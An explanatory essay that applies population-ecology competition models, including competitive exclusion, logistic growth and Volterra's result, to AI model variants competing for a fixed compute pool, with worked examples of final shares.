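# Does selection on a deployment metric leave one surviving AI variant or many?

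## AI variants as competing populations

Suppose a company runs three versions of an AI assistant on a fixed pool of chips with room for 10,000 instances at a time. Every month it gives a larger share of the pool to the versions that scored better with users. After a few years, the pool might hold only one version, or it might still hold all three in lopsided shares that have stopped changing. The difference matters because a version that keeps 2 percent of the pool still does 2 percent of the work, and it may serve the real interests of its users and developers worse than the other two do.

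Ecologists have argued since the early twentieth century about whether competition for food leaves one surviving species or many. Their equations apply with little change to versions of the assistant competing for chips, and so do some of their disagreements.

A *variant* is a version of an AI system (a model, a fine-tune of a model, or an agent with a particular configuration) whose traits pass to its copies. A *copy* is one running instance of a variant, using a fixed amount of computing power. A variant's *share* is its fraction of all copies. The *deployment metric* is the score that determines which variants get more copies. It can be usage, revenue, ratings, task success, or a mixture of these.

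### The conditions for selection

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population vary, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the subject. Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and remarked that cultural transmission would work as well as genes. Selection also doesn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can consume still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

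In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, an early paper applying natural selection to AI, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three of its conditions, which are variation, retention and differential fitness. Retention is the least obvious. Hendrycks counts direct copying, modification of an earlier version, imitation of its behaviour, and even training from scratch, since developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Hendrycks then draws a much stronger conclusion, that agents with weak constraints on their conduct will outcompete more altruistic ones. That conclusion needs more than the three conditions. They guarantee that the variants' shares will change but don't determine how far, so they are equally consistent with one variant surviving or three.

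Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, supplies both variation and inheritance. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a child model's parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) as the result of fine-tuning its parent's parameters on data for one task. Every child therefore starts with its parent's parameters, and fine-tuning then changes them.

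In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of such models. One IBM language model had 146 derivatives over five generations, though only two of its eighteen direct children had derivatives of their own. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to be more alike than a parent and its child, which suggests that models change quickly and in a common direction. The comparison used metadata such as licence, language and task, so it is weaker evidence about inherited behaviour. Inheritance is simpler in the company's pool because each new copy of a variant has the same parameters as the last one.

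Release and retirement produce the unequal spread. In November 2026, OpenAI confirmed when it would withdraw GPT-5.6, despite complaints from users who thought the replacement inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). GPT-6.2 was already rolling out. But Caswell (2026) found in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that retirement almost never means complete deletion. Some models leave the app and keep running behind the scenes, and at least one company keeps its old models in storage. A variant whose share has fallen to zero can therefore come back if someone decides to run it again.

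More recent work treats the conditions for selection as already partly met. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes families of models that replicate through deployment, vary through training and compete for computational resources. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The company with three assistants is a breeder, so its case does not depend on how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. Müller and colleagues dispute that question with a critic in *Reply to Boudry* (2026).

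### Growth without a limit

Let n be the number of copies of one variant. If the company adds copies in proportion to those already running, the number changes at the rate

dn/dt = a·n

and after a time t it has grown from n(0) to n(0)·e^(a·t). The constant a is the *growth rate*: how fast the variant's copies multiply, per copy, when there is room for all. Copies of an assistant do not breed, of course. A constant a describes a company that raises a variant's allotment by a steady percentage.

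Suppose two variants start with 100 copies each and grow exponentially at rates of 0.2 and 0.1 per month. They have about 1,100 and 330 copies after one year, and about 16 million and 40,000 after five. The slower variant has kept growing, to about 400 times its original size, but its share of all copies has fallen from one half to a quarter of one percent. The ratio of the slower variant's copies to the faster's shrinks as e^(−(0.2 − 0.1)·t), where t is in months. With any gap between the growth rates, however small, this ratio approaches zero as long as the growth continues.

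*Struggle for Existence* (Karev and Berezovskaya, 2018), a mathematical study of which growth equations lead to one survivor and which to many, calls this the simplest and "actually trivial" form of the survival of the fittest. The paper points out that it works only if every population grows without end, at which point the model is no longer realistic. In a pool limited to 10,000 copies, the two variants would fill the pool after about 22 and a half months, and the slower one would still hold nearly a tenth of it. What happens after that depends on how growth slows down.

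### Growth with a limit

The standard account of slowing growth is the logistic equation, which Pierre Verhulst found in 1838 and Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed found again in 1920. The Russian biologist G. F. Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), built it up in words before writing it down. A population has some potential increase, the a·n of the last equation. It also has a maximum size, and the difference between that maximum and the present size, divided by the maximum, is the fraction of "still vacant places". Actual growth is the potential increase multiplied by that fraction. With N for the total number of copies and C for the limit, this gives

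dn/dt = a·n·(1 − N/C)

For a population on its own, n and N are equal. When N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches C, the bracket goes to zero and growth stops.

Gause tested the equation on *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled animal that lives in ponds. He put five of them into half a cubic centimetre of nutrient medium and counted them daily for six days. The population levelled off at about 375, and the curve that best fitted the counts had a growth rate of 2.309 per day. His figures from the fitted curve show the brake coming on:

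| Day | Animals | Potential increase per day | Fraction of places vacant | Actual increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 | 47.1 | 0.945 | 44.5 |
| 2 | 137.2 | 316.8 | 0.633 | 200.0 |
| 3 | 319.0 | 736.6 | 0.149 | 109.7 |
| 4 | 369.0 | 852.0 | 0.016 | 13.6 |

By the fourth day the animals could in principle have added 852 to their number and added fewer than 14.

The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra wrote the same idea differently. In his version, growth per individual equals b − d·N, where N is the total number of copies of all variants. A variant stops growing when N reaches b/d, which is called its *carrying capacity*, K. For example, a variant with b = 0.1 per month and d = 0.0000125 has a carrying capacity of 8,000. It grows by 5 percent a month when there are 4,000 copies in total, stops growing at 8,000, and shrinks by 1.25 percent a month at 9,000. Such a variant might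 earn enough to cover its running costs while well-paid tasks are plentiful, but not once other copies have taken most of them.

Gause, following the American mathematician Alfred Lotka, showed that the two forms are equivalent. Multiplying out a·(1 − N/C) gives a − (a/C)·N, which is Volterra's expression with b = a and d = a/C. For the *Paramecium* culture, d is 2.309/375, or about 0.006 per day for each animal present. With only one population so far, either form can be used.

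### Complete competitors

Gause next put two species into the same equations, with coefficients for how much room each takes from the other. He concluded that two species in the same *niche*, or way of life, could not reach equilibrium: "One of the species must eventually disappear." Macmillan's *Competition for a limiting resource* summarises his best-known experiment, now a textbook illustration. *P. caudatum* and its relative *P. aurelia* both reached large numbers when Gause grew them apart, but *P. caudatum* declined to extinction when he grew them together.

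Competitive exclusion is the outcome in which one competitor's share goes to 1 and every other's to 0. *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, by the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1960), gave the idea its usual name and its shortest wording, "Complete competitors cannot coexist", though Hardin admitted that all four words are ambiguous. He thought Gause deserved little credit for the principle because Gause had neither stated it clearly nor claimed to be first. Karev and Berezovskaya reply by quoting Gause's own passage on the niche, which does read like a clear statement. The naturalist Joseph Grinnell had already written in 1904, of two species with similar food habits, that "One will crowd out the other."

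According to Hardin, one population will eventually displace another completely if the two do not interbreed and occupy precisely the same niche, they live in the same place, and one multiplies "even the least bit faster" than the other. His axiom of inequality states that no two real processes are ever exactly equal, so in practice one population always multiplies faster. For the assistant, the same niche means the same tasks and users, the same place means the same pool of chips, and a slight edge in score would be enough for one version to displace the others. Hardin himself applied the principle to business, where he expected unrestrained competition to end in a single victor unless the rivals, for example, formed a cartel or introduced slightly different products.

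He illustrated the third condition with an imaginary savings bank that has two depositors, one earning 2 percent interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to his balance, and the accounts grow again. Eventually the second depositor has everything. The arithmetic is right, although from equal deposits the richer account would take about 47,000 years to reach 99 percent of the total. Unlike Gause's test tube, the bank keeps making room for growth, so the interest never stops. In the logistic equation, growth falls toward zero as the places fill up.

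Experiments cannot settle whether the competitive exclusion principle is true, as Hardin was the first to insist. If one species dies out, the observer takes the principle as confirmed, and if both survive, the observer looks for a subtle difference in how they live. Hardin defended the principle by comparing it to Newton's first law, which also cannot be tested in isolation because no body is free of outside forces. Thomas Park's long series of experiments with two species of flour beetle shows that even a consistent result may reveal little. One species always eliminated the other, but under some fixed conditions the surviving species varied from trial to trial.

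Phytoplankton, the drifting plants and algae of open water, are the standing counterexample to the competitive exclusion principle. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked how so many species of them can live together in nearly uniform surroundings while "all competing for the same sorts of materials". In summer those materials are so scarce that competition ought to be severe, and the principle predicts that only one species should remain. Yet according to Karev and Berezovskaya, more than 30 species often coexist in a small parcel of water. Hutchinson reasoned that because the principle follows mathematically from its postulates, if a counterexample is valid, at least one of the biological postulates must be false in that case. Most critics of his day suspected the assumption of equilibrium, because they thought natural populations never reach it. Other explanations followed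 over the next few decades, including a dozen in one list from 1990. Given so many exceptions, Karev and Berezovskaya wondered whether something was wrong with the principle itself.

Their suspicion falls on Hardin's third condition. "Multiplies faster" can mean two different things, and with several variants in one pool the two forms of the logistic equation no longer coincide. Marking each variant with a subscript i, they become

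dn_i/dt = a_i·n_i·(1 − N/C)

dn_i/dt = n_i·(b_i − d_i·N)

In the first, variants differ in speed, and all of them stop growing at the same total C. In the second, each variant has its own carrying capacity, K_i = b_i/d_i, so one may still be gaining copies at a total where another is already losing them. Gause's animals differed in both respects. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* was better at withstanding the waste products that build up in a crowded culture. *P. caudatum*, the faster species, died out in the textbook experiment. This is only a hint, since the outcome of such contests depends on the culture conditions, but it is a reason to ask whether the company's three assistants differ in speed or in capacity, and whether the number of survivors depends on which.

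## Different growth rates under a shared limit: every variant persists

If the two variants grew at 0.2 and 0.1 per month with nothing to slow them down, the slower one would hold 9.5 percent of the pool when it filled up at 10,000 copies. If both variants follow the logistic equation with the same limit, the pool takes longer to fill, but the slower variant still ends with 9.5 percent, and its share then stops changing.

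Karev and Berezovskaya call this outcome "survival of everybody", and they prove it for any number of variants in any starting proportions. The copies of variant i grow at the rate

dn_i/dt = a_i·n_i·(1 − N/C)

where C is the shared limit, the total at which growth stops for every variant. Read as an allocation rule for the company, the equation gives every variant the same fraction of the copies it would have gained with unlimited chips. With half the pool vacant, every variant gets half of its full increase. With the pool full, no variant gains copies and none loses any.

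### Internal time

Each variant's growth depends on N, and N depends on all the variants, so at first sight one has to solve all the equations together. But the factor 1 − N/C is the same for every variant at every moment, and one running total of it is enough. Let q be that total:

dq/dt = 1 − N/C, with q = 0 at the start

Karev and Berezovskaya call q the *internal time* of the population, which measures its accumulated opportunity to grow. If the pool stays 40 percent full for a month, q increases by 0.6 months. If the pool is completely full all month, q doesn't increase. In Gause's *Paramecium* culture, the three days from day 1 to day 4 added only about 1.25 days to q.

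Putting dq/dt in place of the bracket and dividing by n_i gives

(1/n_i)·dn_i/dt = a_i·dq/dt

The left side is the rate of change of the logarithm of n_i. Over any period, then, the logarithm rises by a_i times the internal time that has passed, and

n_i = n_i(0)·e^(a_i·q)

This is the formula for unlimited growth with q in place of t. In internal time, each variant multiplies as if it were alone in the pool, and the other variants affect it only by slowing q.

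It remains to find how far q goes. Write p_i for the starting share of variant i. Adding up the copies of all variants gives N = N(0)·M(q), where

M(q) = p_1·e^(a_1·q) + p_2·e^(a_2·q) + …

M(q) is the average factor by which the variants have multiplied, weighted by their starting shares. (Statisticians know it as the moment generating function of the growth rates.) Substituting it into the definition of q leaves a single equation, however many variants there are:

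dq/dt = 1 − (N(0)/C)·M(q)

At the start M is 1, and the right side is positive as long as the pool has room. As q increases, M grows and the right side shrinks, reaching zero at q*, the value of q where M equals C/N(0). Internal time approaches q* more and more slowly and never passes it, even over unlimited calendar time.

The final share of variant i is therefore

p_i·e^(a_i·q*) / M(q*)

Karev and Berezovskaya's printed version of this formula lacks the division sign, but *Replicator Equations and Models of Biological Populations and Communities* (Karev and Kareva, 2014) gives it correctly. Neither p_i nor the exponential is zero, and M(q*) is finite, so every variant present at the start has a positive share at the end.

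A cruder argument also shows that every variant persists. No variant in this model ever loses a copy, so one that starts with 50 copies in a pool that holds 10,000 will still have at least 50, or half a percent of the total, when the pool is full.

The condition M(q*) = C/N(0) also explains why the brake did not change the shares of the first two variants. Under this condition, q* is the time at which unlimited growth would have filled the pool, about 22.5 months for those two variants. Logistic growth leads to the state that unlimited growth would have reached at that time, and the pool then stays there.

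### Headroom

Suppose three variants have growth rates of 1, 2 and 3 per month and start with equal numbers of copies. Their final shares depend on the *headroom*, C/N(0), which is the shared limit divided by the starting number of copies.

| Headroom | q* (months) | Final share, rate 1 | Final share, rate 2 | Final share, rate 3 | Final average growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 2.57 |
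| 100 | 1.85 | 2.1% | 13.4% | 84.5% | 2.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.64 | 0.5% | 6.6% | 92.9% | 2.92 |

To get the first row, let x stand for e^q*. The three variants multiply by x, x² and x³, and the average of these has to be 10, so x + x² + x³ = 30 and x = 2.71. The slowest variant multiplies by 2.71, the middle one by 7.35 and the fastest by 19.9. Dividing each number by 30 gives the shares. The slowest variant nearly triples its copies, but its share falls by almost three quarters.

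With a headroom of 10, all the selection that will ever take place in this pool amounts to one month of unlimited growth. Most of it comes early. Internal time stands at about 0.73 months after one calendar month, 0.97 after two and 0.995 after three. Karev and Kareva's equation for the shares shows why it then stops. Writing P_i for the current share of variant i and ā for the current average growth rate, it is

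dP_i/dt = P_i·(a_i − ā)·(1 − N/C)

The difference between a variant's growth rate and the average never disappears. In the first row of the table, the slowest variant ends with a rate of 1 against an average of 2.57. But the last factor goes to zero as the pool fills up, so growth stops and the difference no longer has any effect.

Headroom sets the strength of selection because in this model a variant can gain share only by multiplying more than the others, and headroom is how much multiplying the pool allows. Each tenfold increase in headroom adds only about 0.8 months to q*, since exponential growth covers a factor of ten quickly. It also cuts the slowest variant's share by a factor of a little over four.

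Headroom is also limited in practice, because a company cannot start with less than one copy of a variant. If each of the three variants starts with one copy in a pool of 10,000, the headroom is 3,333, and they end with about 21, 449 and 9,529 copies. With these growth rates, equal starts and a pool of that size, selection cannot make the final split more uneven.

The growth rates affect the final shares only through their ratio. If all three were twice as high, q* would be half as long and the final shares would be the same. A small relative advantage therefore has very little effect, whereas Hardin thought that any advantage was enough. If Hardin's two depositors, who earn 2 and 2.01 percent, start with equal deposits and have a joint ceiling of 100 times their initial balance instead of the periodic confiscation, the second ends with 50.6 percent of the money and the first with 49.4.

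The result also holds with many variants. Kareva (2016), in *Primary and metastatic tumor dormancy as a result of population heterogeneity*, applied the same equations to clones of tumour cells, with growth rates spread continuously from 0 to 1 per month and most cells near the bottom of the range. With headroom of 1,000, the simulated tumour stayed negligibly small for about ten years, grew rapidly, and levelled off with its growth rates still varied. Without a limit, the fastest clones took over. Kareva thinks the outcome with a limit fits tumour biology better, though these are simulations and not counts of real clones.

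### Starting shares

A variant's final share is proportional to its starting share, so the pool's initial mix has a lasting effect. Suppose the variant with a growth rate of 1 is an older assistant that starts with 90 percent of the copies, and the other two start with 5 percent each. With a headroom of 10, the older assistant ends with 41.3 percent of the pool and the fastest newcomer with 48.2 percent. The middle variant, which grows twice as fast as the older assistant, ends with 10.5 percent.

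However, nothing in the model protects a slow variant. Once the pool is full, every variant's growth is zero whatever the mix, so the shares stay as they are. If the company deleted half of the slowest variant's copies and gave the places to the fastest, the new shares would persist just as the old ones had. Ecologists often use "coexistence" in a stronger sense, meaning that a species tends to recover when it becomes rare. In this model a rare variant does not recover, and it survives because competition has stopped.

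Karev and Berezovskaya use the two-species case as a counterexample to Hardin's version of the exclusion principle. They take Gause's competition equations and assume that each species crowds the other exactly as much as it crowds itself. Both species have the same limit, but their growth rates differ, at 0.2 and 0.1. In their view this meets all of Hardin's conditions, yet neither species dies out.

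Hardin could fairly answer that one species multiplies faster only while there is room, and that the principle doesn't apply at the limit, where neither multiplies. But he would then be conceding the main point, that a higher growth rate in an uncrowded pool isn't enough to produce exclusion. A defender of the principle has to show that one variant keeps an advantage once the pool is full.

### Other ways of slowing down

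Real growth curves seldom follow the logistic equation closely. The Gompertz curve, which is common in cancer research, replaces the factor 1 − N/C with the logarithm of C/N. Karev and Berezovskaya cite a 2015 reanalysis by Nedorezov in which it fitted some of Gause's own counts better than the logistic did. They also treat a generalized logistic equation, in which the braking factor is

N^(α−1)·(1 − (N/C)^β)^γ

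The three exponents change how early and how sharply growth slows. Particular values give the curves that Richards and von Bertalanffy introduced.

All of these brakes lead to the same final shares, because the formula n_i = n_i(0)·e^(a_i·q) holds for any factor common to all variants, if q is defined as that factor's running total. Internal time q stops when the factor reaches zero, which happens when N reaches C. Its final value q* therefore again satisfies M(q*) = C/N(0), which does not depend on the shape of the brake. Karev and Berezovskaya compared one von Bertalanffy brake with two Richards brakes at a headroom of 10, for a population whose growth rates followed an exponential distribution. The three curves of internal time rose at slightly different speeds and all levelled off at 0.9.

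In *The HKV method of solving of replicator equations*, Karev (2012) raised the logistic brake to an arbitrary positive power and again found that every clone survived. Squaring it, for example, makes the last vacant places fill much more slowly but would not change the table above. An appendix to Karev and Berezovskaya's paper covers brakes that depend on several totals at once, such as the biomass of a population and the territory it occupies. For a data centre, these might be electricity and memory. Every variant still persists, provided that the shortage slows them all by the same factor and growth eventually stops.

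### Three fates of internal time

For any two variants, the ratio of their copy counts is the starting ratio multiplied by e^((a_i − a_j)·q). Whether the slower-growing variant persists therefore depends on whether q has an upper bound. Karev and Berezovskaya list three possibilities.

If internal time q grows without bound as calendar time t does, the ratio of any slower variant to a faster one goes to zero, and the fastest variant takes over. The simplest case is unlimited exponential growth, where q equals t.

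It may also become infinite in finite time, for instance if every variant's growth rate rises in proportion to the total number of copies. No real population can grow this way for long. Karev and Berezovskaya call the outcome "survival of the common", but by their own formula the fastest-growing variant still wins, however rare it was at the start.

*Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* traces the label to a different model, by Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith, who described self-copying molecules before the origin of life with the equation dx/dt = k·x^p. Here x is the concentration of one type of molecule and k is its rate constant, so each type's growth depends on its own abundance, with no factor common to all types. If p is greater than 1, an abundant type grows faster per molecule than a rare one, and a type with a head start can outcompete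 one with a higher k. If p is less than 1, rare types grow faster per molecule, and all types survive.

Chemists have a physical reason to consider the last case. According to *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, single strands can pair with one another, and this inhibition may make growth slower than exponential. But Karev and Berezovskaya object that when p is below 1, the growth rate per molecule becomes infinite as a type dwindles to nothing, and that every type survives only because of this unrealistic feature. Their logistic model does not give rare variants this advantage.

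The third possibility is the one derived above, in which internal time stops at a finite q* and every variant persists. According to Karev and Berezovskaya, models with a single common factor have no fourth outcome. Strictly, that holds if internal time only moves forward. In an overfull pool, 1 − N/C is negative, so q decreases and the variants with the highest growth rates shrink fastest.

### When the fittest wins too late

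Survival of the fittest can also be correct in theory and have little bearing on what anyone observes. Karev and Berezovskaya's example is what they call a frequency-dependent model, in which a variant's copies increase in proportion to its share:

dn_i/dt = a_i·n_i/N

A company would produce this pattern if it added a fairly steady number of copies each month and divided them among the variants according to share and growth rate. The common factor is now 1/N. Because N grows roughly in proportion to t, internal time q grows only like the logarithm of t. It still has no ceiling, so the fastest variant's share goes to 1.

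Karev and Berezovskaya computed how long this takes for growth rates spread between 0 and 1, with lower rates more common and a starting population of size 1. Under unlimited exponential growth, internal time reaches 10, 15 and 20 at t = 10, 15 and 20. In the frequency-dependent model, it reaches them at about t = 1,015, t = 86,030 and t = 8.97 million. If the unit is a month, the last figure is about 750,000 years. These times are proportional to the starting population, so a pool that begins with 100 times as many copies takes 100 times as long.

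The three variants with rates 1, 2 and 3 behave the same way. If each starts with one copy, the slowest falls to 1 percent of the total after 2.2 months of exponential growth. In the frequency-dependent model, the same decline takes 28 years, and falling to 0.1 percent takes another 850 years. An observer would find all three variants in use at any date that mattered to the company, and could easily conclude that they would coexist permanently.

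Adding a shared limit to the frequency-dependent model lets every variant survive again. The final shares are the ones in the table, but the pool takes longer to reach them.

### The assumption behind the shared limit

The persistence result depends on a condition that is easy to overlook in the usual form of the logistic equation. In Volterra's form, b_i − d_i·N, all variants share a limit C only if d_i equals a_i/C for each one. With a limit of 10,000 and growth rates of 1, 2 and 3 per month, d_i is 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003. The variant that grows three times as fast as the slowest in an empty pool must therefore also slow down three times as much for each copy added to the pool.

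Karev's *On mathematical theory of selection* (2008) gives proportional growth and mortality coefficients as the case in which a population stays mixed indefinitely. In *Dynamics of inhomogeneous populations and global demography models*, Karev fitted a logistic-type model with a shared limit to two thousand years of world population figures. The model fit the total population well, but the total does not show whether every subpopulation persisted. Karev thought the model's prediction that every subpopulation would last "might not be entirely realistic", but assuming that the two coefficients are independent seemed worse to him because it left a single subpopulation in the world.

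Writing on the history of the logistic equation, the biologist Mallet (2012) considers the fixed limit something of an accident. Verhulst's original equation, like Volterra's, had no separate symbol for the limit. The version with one spread through a 1930 textbook by Raymond Pearl, who wanted to predict the maximum size of human populations, and Gause adopted it because it came with a convenient method of fitting curves. In Mallet's view, generations of ecologists have therefore wrongly treated a population's equilibrium as a fixed quantity of resources, rather than as the balance between growth and crowding. On that reading, a variant that grows faster and suffers no more from crowding would also level off at a higher total, so the variants would no longer share a limit.

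The standard account of competition does not link speed to crowding in this way. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* describes exponential replicators sharing one resource in a chemostat, a vessel with a constant flow of fresh medium in and used medium out. The best replicator ends with a growth rate of zero, while all the others have negative rates and disappear. In Karev and Berezovskaya's logistic model, all the rates reach zero together.

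A pool of chips could be a shared limit, because it has the same number of places, say 10,000, whichever variant occupies them. But a cap on the total doesn't guarantee that every variant stops growing at that total, or that the company leaves existing copies alone once the pool is full. If the variants' carrying capacities differ even slightly, the slower-growing variant can take over the whole pool.

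## Different carrying capacities: one variant survives

Suppose three variants each grow at a rate of 1 per month in a nearly empty pool. The first stops growing when the pool holds 100 copies in total, the second at 95 and the third at 50. With 98 copies in the pool, the first is still growing by 2 percent a month, the second is shrinking by about 3 percent a month, and the third is shrinking at a rate that would halve it in about three weeks. The first variant's growth pushes the total toward 100, and at that total both of the others shrink.

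Volterra's form of the logistic equation describes this case:

dn_i/dt = n_i·(b − d_i·N)

For now, b is the same for every variant, so the one with the smallest d has the largest carrying capacity, K_i = b/d_i. Karev and Berezovskaya prove that this variant ends up with the whole pool.

### Why the rivals disappear

Their proof uses a running total again, this time of N itself. Let S be that total in copy-months, so that 100 copies running for one month add 100 to it. Dividing the equation by n_i and adding up over time gives

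n_i = n_i(0)·e^(b·t − d_i·S)

Let variant 1 be the leader, the one with the smallest d. In the ratio of any other variant to the leader, the term b·t cancels:

n_i/n_1 = (n_i(0)/n_1(0))·e^(−(d_i − d_1)·S)

The ratio goes to zero if S grows without bound. If S never passed some number B, variant i would have at least n_i(0)·e^(b·t − d_i·B) copies at time t, which grows without bound. N would then grow without bound too, and S, which adds up N over time, would eventually pass B, contradicting the assumption. So S grows without bound, every rival's share goes to zero, and the total settles at b/d_1.

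Under a shared limit, selection depended on internal time, which adds up the vacant places and stops growing when there are none. S adds up the occupied places instead, so it keeps growing every month even when the pool is full. This provides the lasting advantage that the defense of Hardin's principle lacked. In this model, Hardin's third condition is enough for exclusion if "multiplies faster" means multiplying faster at the same crowded total.

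Karev and Berezovskaya also derive the result from an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970. In this model, the equation implies that the average value of d in the pool falls at a rate of N times the variance of d. The average therefore keeps falling toward the smallest value present as long as the variants differ in how much crowding slows them.

### How long exclusion takes

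Once the total is close to the leader's capacity K_1, a rival's copies change at the rate b − d_i·K_1, which is negative. For the variant with a capacity of 95 the rate is −0.053 per month, so its numbers halve about every 13 months. For the variant with a capacity of 50 it is −1, and its numbers halve every 0.7 months. If each of the three starts with a single copy, their shares develop as follows:

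| Month | Capacity 100 | Capacity 95 | Capacity 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 6 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 12 | 60% | 40% | under 0.1% |
| 24 | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| 60 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 120 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0% |

The weakest variant reaches about ten copies in the fourth month, when the total passes 50, and has fallen below one by the end of the eighth. The middle variant lasts much longer. It still has a quarter of the pool after two years, and its share falls by little more than one percentage point a month during the second year. Ordinary variation in usage could easily hide a decline that slow.

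Closer contests take longer still. A rival with a capacity of 99 would lose half its copies about every 69 months, and one with a capacity of 99.9 about every 58 years, so a near-tie can look like coexistence for decades. The ratio of the rival's copies to the leader's distinguishes the two cases. Under a shared limit it levels off as the pool fills up, but here it keeps falling, by about 5 percent a month in the contest between 100 and 95.

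Starting numbers affect only the timing. Suppose the variant with a capacity of 95 already fills the pool when a single copy of the variant with a capacity of 100 arrives. The second variant takes about seven and a half years to become as common as the first, and then replaces it completely. Under a shared limit, a single copy that arrived in a full pool would have stayed a single copy.

### When growth rates differ too

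Real variants will rarely have exactly the same b. If both b and d differ, growth per copy is b_i − d_i·N, and the variant with the highest b may not have the smallest d.

The two-variant case is nearly a century old. According to *Coexistence of Two Competitors on One Resource*, Volterra was apparently the first to use a mathematical model to show that two species cannot always share a resource indefinitely. The proof in Volterra (1928), *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species*, takes only a few lines. Divide each variant's growth per copy by its own d:

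(1/d_i)·(b_i − d_i·N) = K_i − N

The total N now enters in the same way for every variant, so subtracting one variant's expression from another's removes it. What remains is that the difference

(1/d_1)·ln n_1 − (1/d_i)·ln n_i

rises at the constant rate K_1 − K_i, however the total moves in the meantime. Let variant 1 be the one with the largest capacity. Its numbers cannot rise forever, because it stops growing once the total reaches K_1. The difference can therefore keep rising only if ln n_i goes to minus infinity, which means that variant i dies out. Once the leader's numbers have settled, the rival's decline at a rate of d_i·(K_1 − K_i).

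So the variant with the largest ratio b/d survives. Volterra, who was thinking of fish, let the two species eat different amounts, so N in the equation became the total drain on the food supply. How much each species eats affects how many survivors the food can support but not which species survives. By the same reasoning, a variant whose copies each used twice the computing power would not lose for that reason, provided its b/d was still larger when crowding was measured in computing power.

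A variant can lead for a long time and still lose. A fast variant with b = 3 and d = 0.03 has a capacity of 100, and a slow one with b = 1 and d = 0.009 has a capacity of 111. If each starts with one copy, the fast variant has 93 copies and the slow one 7 after six months, and after a year they have 88 and 13. By then the total is slightly above 100, so the fast variant is shrinking while the slow one still grows by almost 10 percent a month. They are equal after about 27 months, and after 47 the fast variant has less than one copy left. A company that retired the weaker performer after a six-month trial would have retired the slow variant, even though it would eventually have replaced the fast one.

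Gause's two *Paramecium* species may have been an example of this, since the faster-growing one died out and the one that tolerated crowding survived.

### From two variants to any number

Ackleh, Marshall, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (1999), in *Survival of the Fittest in a Generalized Logistic Model*, proved the result for a continuous range of variants. The whole population becomes concentrated in the subpopulation with the highest ratio of growth to mortality (their name for b/d), and the total settles at that ratio. Ackleh, Marshall and Heatherly (2000), in *Extinction in a Generalized Lotka-Volterra Predator-Prey Model*, describe that set-up as including every combination of b from one interval and d from another. The winner then has both the highest b and the lowest d, so there is no conflict between speed and tolerance of crowding. Karev and Berezovskaya sometimes summarise the finding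 as survival of the largest b and the smallest d, which is right only for a population that contains a variant with both. It does not hold for the contest between 100 and 111, where the winner had the smaller b.

*Rate distributions and survival of the fittest* (Ackleh, Fitzpatrick and Thieme, 2005) dropped that restriction and let growth and mortality vary nonlinearly with crowding. A later version, *Selection-Mutation Differential Equations* (Ackleh, Cleveland and Thieme, 2014), defines a variant's carrying capacity directly, as the total at which its births and deaths balance. If births never increase and deaths never decrease as the pool gets more crowded, the variant with the largest capacity wins, provided it is present at the start.

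The 2014 paper connects this to a standard test from evolutionary game theory, in which one variant fills the pool to its own capacity and a few copies of another are then added to see whether they increase. The newcomer increases if its capacity is larger than the resident's and dies out if it is smaller. The variant that passes this test against every rival is the one with the largest capacity, regardless of how fast it grows in an empty pool.

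These proofs all assume that crowding acts on every variant through a single number, the total. *Competitive Exclusion* (Armstrong and McGehee, 1980) lists further conditions behind Volterra's result, including a uniform environment, a resource of uniform quality, and no time lags or outside changes. Coexistence is possible in many cases where one of these conditions fails. For example, two predator species can live on a single prey species if they eat it at different stages of its life.

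### Exact ties

If two or more variants share the largest b/d, all of them survive. Karev and Berezovskaya prove this for any finite number of variants in their Theorem A, which also gives the final shares. Every variant with a smaller ratio still disappears.

The shares follow from Volterra's trick. For two tied variants, K_1 − K_i is zero, so the difference between their values of (1/d)·ln n never changes. Each tied variant therefore multiplies by e^(d_i·w), where w is the same for all of them and makes their copies add up to the common capacity.

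Suppose two variants both have a capacity of 100, one with b = 1 and d = 0.01, the other with b = 2 and d = 0.02. Each starts with five copies. Because the second has twice the d, it grows by a factor of x² when the first grows by a factor of x. Their final total is 100, so 5x + 5x² = 100, which gives x = 4. The first variant ends with 20 copies and the second with 80. If a third variant with a capacity of 90 starts alongside them with 50 copies, it delays this outcome but dies out and leaves the split at 20 to 80.

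Karev and Berezovskaya's example starts with 100 variants in equal numbers. Fifty are tied for the largest ratio, with values of d from 0.1 to 5, and the other 50 vanish. When the common capacity is three times the starting population, the tied variant with the largest d ends with 5.9 percent of the total and the one with the smallest d ends with 0.35 percent. When the capacity is only 0.3 times the starting population, even the tied variants shrink, and those with a large d shrink most, so the variant with the largest d ends with 1.1 percent and the one with the smallest d ends with 3.3 percent.

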